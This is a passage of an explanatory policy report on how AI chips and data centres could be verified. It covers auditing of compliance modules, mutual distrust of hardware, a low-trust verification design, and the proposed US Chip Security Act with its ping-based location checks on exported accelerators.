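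BIS could reduce these problems by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fund to which all importers contribute. This would sacrifice some of the price competition that makes the proposal attractive, but the audits are so cheap that the loss seems acceptable. BIS could also repeat a random one in 20 inspections, which would add about 42 visits a year per million chips. If an auditor responsible for a million chips falsified a tenth of its reports, BIS would have a 99% chance of rechecking at least one of the false ones.

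A private auditor also needs the importer's permission to enter a foreign data centre, and the host government may still forbid the visit or demand to see the findings. A BIS inspector needs permission to work abroad too, but the US government can negotiate for it.

Government inspectors need supervision too. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS wasn't effectively monitoring some checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong, according to Salehi, a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank. BIS accepted the inspector general's recommendations. This is a reason for someone outside BIS to recheck its work, just as BIS would recheck the auditors'.

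Auditors should state how thorough their audit was. AI assurance levels, a scale published in January 2026 for audits of AI developers, run from 1 to 4. Level 1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited time. Level 4 is continuous verification that should withstand deliberate deception, and it includes short-notice inspections and destructive testing. Its designers say level 4 isn't feasible yet. The scale is for developers' safety and security claims in general, but a similar one would suit compliance modules, because "audited" could otherwise mean anything from a walk around a warehouse to a laboratory examination of dismantled boards.

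### What each side fears about the module

Even an honest and thorough inspector has to rely on the module, and each side will distrust one supplied by the other. The verifier will fear that the operator's module sends false reports, and the operator will fear that the verifier's module copies AI models and customer data or can disable the servers.

At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. American politicians had been calling for chips that could report their location, and the regulator wanted to know whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. TRT World reports that Nvidia firmly denies the allegation. In a public reply that August, the company said its chips did not have backdoors or kill switches and should not have them,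 and it distinguished these from optional software that the customer controls.

Nvidia's denial may well be true, but the Chinese regulator had no good way to confirm it. An American inspector would be in a similar position if a Chinese operator told them a module was genuine. Nvidia also has to obey American law, so its promise about today's chips doesn't rule out a future order from Washington.

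Other buyers may have the same concern. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for other suppliers if they associate American chips with built-in monitoring. That would reduce American sales and also weaken verification, because a register based on factory records works best while a few companies make nearly all the chips.

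### Ways to make a module that both sides trust

Publishing the module's circuit diagrams and software lets both sides see what it is designed to do without relying on each other's description, and lets independent researchers look for flaws. Open designs already exist for the part of a chip that stores keys and checks firmware. Ansari mentions two, OpenTitan and Caliptra, which Petrie and colleagues recommend for their guarantee processor. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so the operator could still receive a chip with something extra in it.

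Engineers from both sides could make the module together, agreeing on the design, watching production and following the finished modules to the data centre. This would make crude substitutions much harder, but a chip factory would have to show its methods to foreign observers, who still couldn't see everything. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that determine how transistors behave. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage would be nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

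The two sides can check the modules by choosing some at random and taking them apart. Suppose the example data centre needs 12,500 modules and the maker delivers 12,600. Both sides seal the batch, jointly select 100 modules at random, and dismantle them in a laboratory before any module has handled the operator's data. Neither side can ensure that an altered module ends up in a particular server or stays out of the laboratory. If 1% of the batch had been altered, they would have about a 64% chance of dismantling at least one altered module. If only ten modules had been altered, the chance would be about 8%.

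As with on-site inspections, this works less well for the 25 gateways at the edge of the network. The two sides would need to order 500, dismantle 475 and install the remaining 25 to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered gateway. That might be affordable for a simple device. The laboratory can still miss an alteration to the dopants, and it may not recognise a backdoor if every unit has the same one.

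Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the ways to check a chip from design to manufacture in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and found that no single technique gives enough protection. According to Cankaya and colleagues, this conclusion applies to a highly capable opponent, who might hide malicious circuits in an outside supplier's component, alter the dopants, or swap a piece of silicon inside a finished package. A software update can't fix any of these once the chip is in use.

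Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several techniques and reserving the most demanding checks for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. They also suggest neutral verification authorities and ways for manufacturers to share evidence without exposing trade secrets. This advice is sensible for compliance modules, which are fewer and simpler than the accelerators they supervise. But both rivals would have to see the authority as neutral, and it would depend on the same imperfect techniques.

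### A system without a shared chip

The alternative is a system that does not depend on a chip both sides trust. Cankaya, who also led the work on the Secure Gateway Device, set out a complete system of this kind in a 2026 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. According to the draft, arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

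The draft assumes the worst about both sides. The operator is a government working with all its companies to hide forbidden work, and the verifier is a rival government trying to steal the operator's secrets. Each side treats every processor that it didn't make at home as hostile, even after inspecting it. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. As with the Secure Gateway Device, network taps give both sides hashes of the data passing in and out of a group of servers, and the operator keeps the data.
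2. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator enters the matching data into a small, isolated facility inside its own data centre.
3. The facility contains at least three separate computer systems with different supply chains. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests it against the agreed rules.
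4. The three systems compare their results. If they agree, a very short verdict leaves the facility, and both sides receive the same copy. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

To get a false pass, the operator would have to corrupt the verifier's own computer and make it produce a plausible answer. To steal a model, the verifier would have to get extra information past the operator's comparison of the results and out through equipment the operator controls. That equipment re-sends each outgoing message with its own laser and timing to remove hidden signals. The verifier checks a copy, much as with the gateway's hashes.

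Repeating AI computations requires fast chips, which are too complex for either side to secure completely. Each side would therefore use a simple processor of its own to control an ordinary accelerator. The processor gives the accelerator the inputs but not the answer the operator claims to have obtained, so a sabotaged accelerator can't just return that answer.

Both sides need to trust only simple physical parts, such as splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If an inspector needs to cut a part open, technicians can replace it with a spare and send the original to a laboratory.

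This workaround is clever and more promising than another attempt at a perfect chip, but nobody has built the whole system. The draft assumes secure installation and lists how to fit and power the taps among its open questions. It also requires continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and what they touch. To stop inspectors from spying, the operator could insist on teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch each other.

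A mismatch alone wouldn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A dishonest verifier could also cause faults on purpose to extract information, since each fault can leak one bit. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults and a fixed procedure for investigating them, but doesn't settle the political part of that procedure.

The draft aims for deployment within weeks or months at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For the example data centre, which has $2.6 billion of servers and networking, those limits are $260 million and $26 million. These figures are design requirements rather than estimates of the actual cost.

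### Domestic rules and treaties between rivals

A domestic regulator can use a simpler system. It can approve one model of module after an independent laboratory has tested it, and punish the maker if it lies. If an operator suspects the module is leaking its secrets, the operator can go to court. The cheapest reasonable arrangement is for operators to declare their systems, the chip maker to supply records and signed reports, and accredited auditors to inspect a random sample. Government inspectors can recheck some of the audits and investigate suspicious cases. Ansari thinks even adapted versions of the counters in today's chips could be useful in the near term where operators cooperate.

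Penalties also make up for imperfect checks. Cankaya uses the standard rule that, to deter an opponent who wants to remain undetected, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught must exceed the expected gain. If a company could gain $100 million by switching off its modules and had a 25% chance of being caught, a penalty above $400 million would be enough to deter it. A domestic regulator can set that penalty by law.

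In a treaty between rival states, no court can impose a penalty, and even the certainty of being caught may not deter a government that expects a lasting military advantage from a secret AI programme. A treaty therefore needs faster and more reliable checks than a domestic law, even though its inspectors have less power.

Each state will also want evidence from equipment it controls. An international agency could organise the visits and employ inspectors from both sides, but its certificate for a module wouldn't reassure a state that distrusted the factory that made it. Private auditors might help with routine counting, although a company based in either country could come under pressure from its government. Verification seems to require some combination of selecting modules at random, dismantling them and giving each side separate computers.

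Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states couldn't yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified. The estimate seems plausible for the engineering, but it depends on rivals letting each other's experts into their data centres long before either side trusts the results.

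Export controls fall between these two cases. The American government wants to check chips in countries where it has no general right of entry, and it relies on an American company to make those chips. A foreign operator may fear spying, as a party to a treaty might, but it gets no right to inspect American data centres in return. It does get the chips, so whether it accepts a module will depend partly on whether it can buy comparable chips without one.

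## A current test: verifying the location of exported AI chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips in a third country and moving them to China. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, a bill against this smuggling. Compliance would be easier to check than with most rules for AI hardware, because the regulator would need to know only where each exported chip is, not what it computes. The bill also doesn't depend on a new device, because the compliance module could be the secret key already inside the chip plus some software on the server.

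### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By November it was part of the Senate's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed it. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill, and the bill's text had changed little, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to vote, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

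The negotiators hadn't yet released the final wording, but Huizenga drafted a detailed version for the House in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It covers chips and computers in the export categories for advanced AI hardware (mainly 3A090 and 4A090), if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. Ordinary central processors and network-switch chips are exempt. The requirements apply when someone exports a product, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. They don't apply to chips in the United States.

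Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product sent abroad. The definition is broad:

| Mechanism | What the regulator learns | How a smuggler could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | Someone counted the machines on a certain day | Use dummies, or move the chips afterwards |
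| Periodic statements from a company that controls the chips | The company says it can account for all of them | Deceive the company, or find one that doesn't look closely |
| Timed replies to a trusted server, which the bill calls "ping-based" | A device with the chip's key is within a certain distance | Extract the key, or stop replying |
| Any other method that gives the Secretary "significant confidence" | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

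The bill's "attestations" are statements by a company, unlike the attestations described earlier, which come from a device. The company must be American, a subsidiary of an American company, or one that the Secretary considers reliable. An American company must also show that it continuously controls the chips, including their repair and disposal.

The law could lead to a strict system or only an annual form, because it requires just one mechanism and lets the Secretary choose different ones for different countries and companies. An American cloud company with a data centre in Ireland might only have to file statements, while a new company in Malaysia might need both timed replies and inspections.

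The June text also leaves open whether problems must be reported. The 2025 bill would have required exporters to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. A December explainer in The Standard still describes notification as a requirement. But under the June text, the Secretary's final rule "may" require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The rule may also require reports of evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or deceive the mechanism.

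The June text doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a feature that stops chips from working outside a permitted area, or any physical change to the hardware for checking location. The system would be fail-open, meaning a smuggled chip would keep working.

After the bill becomes law, the Secretary would have 210 days to report to Congress on the options, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. The first mechanisms would have to use techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, so features that chips already have would matter most. The Secretary would later review possible improvements and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. That estimate would be valuable because a mechanism that costs $100,000 per chip to defeat could stop a smuggler but probably not a state.

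### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

Timing works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh challenge, as in the identity check described earlier, and times the signed reply. If the round trip took *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is:

*d* = 300 km × *t* ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the division by two allows for the return journey.

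Suppose the approved site is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is 30 kilometres away in Singapore. If a valid reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres from the landmark. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China, but it could be almost anywhere in Peninsular Malaysia or in parts of Indonesia.

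Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, which would reduce the limit to 400 kilometres. The larger limit is safer, because radio and satellite signals travel at nearly full speed.

A slow reply doesn't show that the chip has moved, because network congestion can also delay messages. Congestion can't make a reply arrive early, so the landmark can send 100 challenges and use the fastest reply. The time the chip takes to sign is a bigger problem. If signing added 10 milliseconds, the total reply time would be 14 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,100 kilometres away, and the landmark could no longer rule out Hainan. The verifier could subtract the signing time if it knew how fast the chip can sign. But for every millisecond it subtracted by mistake, the chip could be 150 kilometres further away than the calculation suggests.

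Timing also mostly solves the forwarding problem described earlier. An operator can still forward the challenge from Johor to Shenzhen, but the reply will arrive too late. However, an operator who steals the chip's key can defeat the check by using a copy in Johor to answer the landmark while the chip runs in China.

The method is weaker near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a signed reply in under a millisecond. Inspections would probably be more useful at a site like that.

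Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, using servers from Google's cloud service. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Changing the chips' firmware might cost less than $1 million.

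### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that could support such a system. In December 2025, it announced the optional monitoring tool mentioned earlier, which became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. The tool is free.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols the server with Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, the agent reports how busy the GPUs are, their temperature and power use, and any faults in the GPUs or their connections. It only reads this information and can't change how a GPU runs. The agent's source code is public, so customers can see what it collects.

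The software's most useful feature for a regulator is a daily integrity check, in which a separate Nvidia service passes or fails each GPU's attestation report. The check works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of Hopper chips, such as the H100, can use the rest of the software. The restriction seems to come from the software, since the H100 can sign reports about itself.

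An operator can switch all of this off. NVIDIA's *Usage* manual gives one command to stop the agent and another to "unenroll" the server, which deletes its credentials so that it sends nothing more until someone enrols it again. An offline mode saves data to files on the server. These features are sensible in a maintenance tool, since companies need to retire machines, but a smuggler could use them to stop a server from reporting.

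The manuals give less assurance about location. Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones", which NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes as machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, a state or a country. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory* page, the operator's own agent supplies the zone's name, and a server without one appears as "Unassigned". An operator could therefore label a server in Shenzhen as being in "Johor".

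Nvidia has a better method. In December 2025 TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated a feature that estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers. The May launch announcement doesn't mention this feature. A regulator would need to know whether a reported location comes from a measured delay or a label the operator typed.

### From an optional tool to a condition of sale

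In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring new cloud companies in Southeast Asia to sign up for its chip-tracking software if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the software remained voluntary for everyone else, and that Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

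On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so that they can show what chips they have, and where, when the Commerce Department audits them. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI computing. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

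Nvidia left out many of the details that would show how strict this is. It gave neither a start date nor an exact method for checking location during an audit (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026), and it hasn't said what happens to a customer that doesn't comply (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

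Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as the example data centre contains. Epoch AI estimated the world's AI computing power in March 2026 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The covered GPUs would make up 0.5% of that total if they were all H100s, or 1.2% if each were worth 2.5 H100s. The comparison is rough because the total includes chips from Google and other companies, as well as many Nvidia GPUs in the United States, where the bill wouldn't apply. Some of the covered GPUs are probably in the United States too, since early users of the software included Lambda, an American cloud company.

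Coverage should rise quickly if Nvidia enforces the new requirement. In the meantime, a company that buys chips to smuggle them is unlikely to volunteer.

### How the five claims fare

*Every covered system is on the register.* The bill would help considerably here by letting the Secretary keep a record of each covered product's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. The record could include chips that are already abroad, though the requirement to have the mechanisms wouldn't apply to those chips until someone exported or transferred them again.

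Filling in the record would be difficult. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had taken servers with Nvidia chips into China, and said the supply chain was too complicated to track. He said the chips had got there through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Fleet Intelligence doesn't solve this, because a server appears in its inventory only after the operator enrols it.

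For Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the daily signature is good evidence that each system contains a genuine module, since a dummy server couldn't produce it. Inspectors on Nvidia's planned site visits should also collect signed replies, because checking labels isn't enough.

*The module is correctly placed.* This is the easiest claim to satisfy, because the key is already inside the accelerator. Only the landmark has to be placed close enough to rule out a forbidden country. The agent is less well placed because it runs on a computer that the operator controls. The operator could therefore alter any reading that the GPU hasn't signed, including power use and the name of the compute zone.

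*Checking that the module is on.* The operator can turn the agent off with a single command, and the verifier then learns only that the reports have ended. The chip keeps running, because the bill doesn't require it to stop and Nvidia's software doesn't stop it.

*Nothing has changed since the last check.* This claim is relatively easy to verify for location. An operator can bypass a network tap for an afternoon and reconnect it before the inspector arrives, but a smuggled chip has to stay in China to be useful there. A check every week or two would soon show that the chip had gone, as long as somebody followed up when it didn't reply.

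Even if all five claims hold, a Chinese company can use the chips without moving them. Many Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, and a timed reply from Malaysia would be the same whoever the customer was. The Commerce Department introduced new rules on remote access in November 2026, but enforcing them depends on knowing who the customers are.

### When a chip stops reporting

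A smuggled chip will probably send no reports rather than report from the wrong country, so the system depends on how the regulator treats missing reports. A chip may report from Malaysia for three months and then stop, or it may never report at all.

Chips that never report may be the more common problem, because smugglers often divert chips in transit. Avellar notes that timing checks reveal little while chips are in shipment or storage. A final rule should therefore set a deadline for the first signed reply, perhaps 60 or 90 days after delivery to allow for the normal delay before a new cluster starts up. If no reply arrived by then, an auditor would have to see the chip. The deadline could stop the same buyer from receiving a second and third shipment, though it wouldn't prevent a theft.

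Chips that stop reporting would be much harder to sort out. Suppose a million exported accelerators are on the system and about 9% fail each year, the rough rate from Meta's Llama 3 training. That would be about 90,000 failures, or nearly 250 a day. A smuggler who moved 3,200 chips and reported them as broken would add less than 4% to the year's failures. Even if repair records and returned parts explained 99% of the failures, 900 cases a year would remain, and BIS could barely fit them into the 1,500 checks it does each year.

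If a chip's silence looks suspicious, BIS can investigate, but it can't switch the chip off. It can seek penalties under export law, which would treat a breach of the new rules like any other violation, or refuse later licences. Nvidia can also stop selling to the customer. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies it, and Nvidia says it hasn't found proof.

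Losing access to new Nvidia chips is a heavy penalty for a real cloud company that wants to keep growing, but no penalty for a shell company created to make one purchase.

### Who would do the work, and what it would cost

BIS would have to run the system, and it has only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. According to Avellar, as of July 2026 the bureau was struggling to carry out even its current checks because of its small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar expects that this would still not be enough.

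The Chip Security Act would add little to BIS's staff and spending. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would require 10 more full-time BIS employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, and would cost $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. That is about $2 million a year, less than 0.5% of the 2027 budget request.

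The estimate covers writing the rules, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports for Congress. It doesn't include following up on chips that don't respond, unless that counts as identifying unlicensed exporters. If BIS spent the entire $2 million on private audits at the estimated $2.50 per chip per year, it could check about 800,000 chips, but it would have no money left for the other work, including writing the rules.

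The budget office also expects the cost to private companies to stay below $214 million a year, the level at which American law treats a mandate as expensive. This estimate covers only companies that don't need an export licence but would have to supply information. It leaves out what chip tracking would cost exporters of advanced chips, because they already need licences and the office doesn't count new licence conditions as mandates.

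Timed replies are probably the cheapest mechanism for a large fleet. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that this ping-based option was the cheapest, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. By the earlier estimates, landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, as much as private audits of one to five million chips. Landmarks would be cheaper for larger fleets, because the number needed depends on how many places have data centres and hardly at all on how many chips they hold.

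But this comparison leaves out the cost of investigating chips that don't reply. If 900 unexplained failures a year each required a site visit at about $3,000, the visits would cost $2.7 million, more than the lowest estimate for the landmarks. Remote video checks would be cheaper for the less suspicious cases.

### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The sponsors had said from the start that the technology existed. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't confirm his account (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately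 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

Nvidia's announcement of 30 November supports Foster's side, since a company can hardly require customers to use a location-verification tool if no such tool can work. It is still fair to call timed replies "untested" on a large scale, because the known demonstrations were small. The 100,000 GPUs on Fleet Intelligence show that the agent can run on a large fleet, but not that its location estimates are accurate.

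Some critics also thought the original 180-day deadline was unrealistic, because a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. The June text allows a year and doesn't require new hardware, which addresses most of this objection.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the bill would create new security weaknesses. Manufacturers sell the same chips to American companies, hospitals and government agencies, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking feature could learn where sensitive computers are, or disable them. The center compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency designed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the following year.

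This objection applied more strongly to the 2025 bill, which required the government to study ways to modify or disable smuggled chips. The June text drops that requirement and states that nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or to seriously weaken a chip's security. A timed reply also needs much less access than the Clipper chip gave, because the chip signs a random number and reveals none of its data. Some risk remains because the agent would run on thousands of servers and Nvidia's cloud service would hold a list of what is in them. Publishing the agent's code helps both attackers and defenders find flaws.

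The center also says, correctly, that delay-based methods are unreliable for finding a precise location. But a regulator that only needs to know whether a chip is in China can tolerate an error of several hundred kilometres in most of Southeast Asia. The center warns that operators could fake their location, which is a more serious problem for labels like Fleet Intelligence's compute zones than for signed and timed replies.

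NVIDIA's *Usage* manual says the agent should use less than 1% of a server's processor time and under 500 megabytes of memory. Lost sales could cost more if foreign buyers come to see tracked chips as a backdoor. The June text lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions are met. The Secretary must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

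Nvidia has also questioned whether the problem is large enough to justify the rule. According to Infobae, it said in October 2026 that the known diversion of American chips was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. The size of the dummy-server case, taken alone, partly supports this. At $26,000 per accelerator, the $510 million worth of servers in that case would hold about 20,000 accelerators, less than 2% of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners. But 20,000 accelerators could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months at peak speed, and nobody knows how many cases investigators have missed.

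Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to check its own licence before going online, much like the licensing schemes described earlier. That could stop smuggled chips from working, but foreign buyers who already distrust a location check would have much more reason to distrust a licence requirement.
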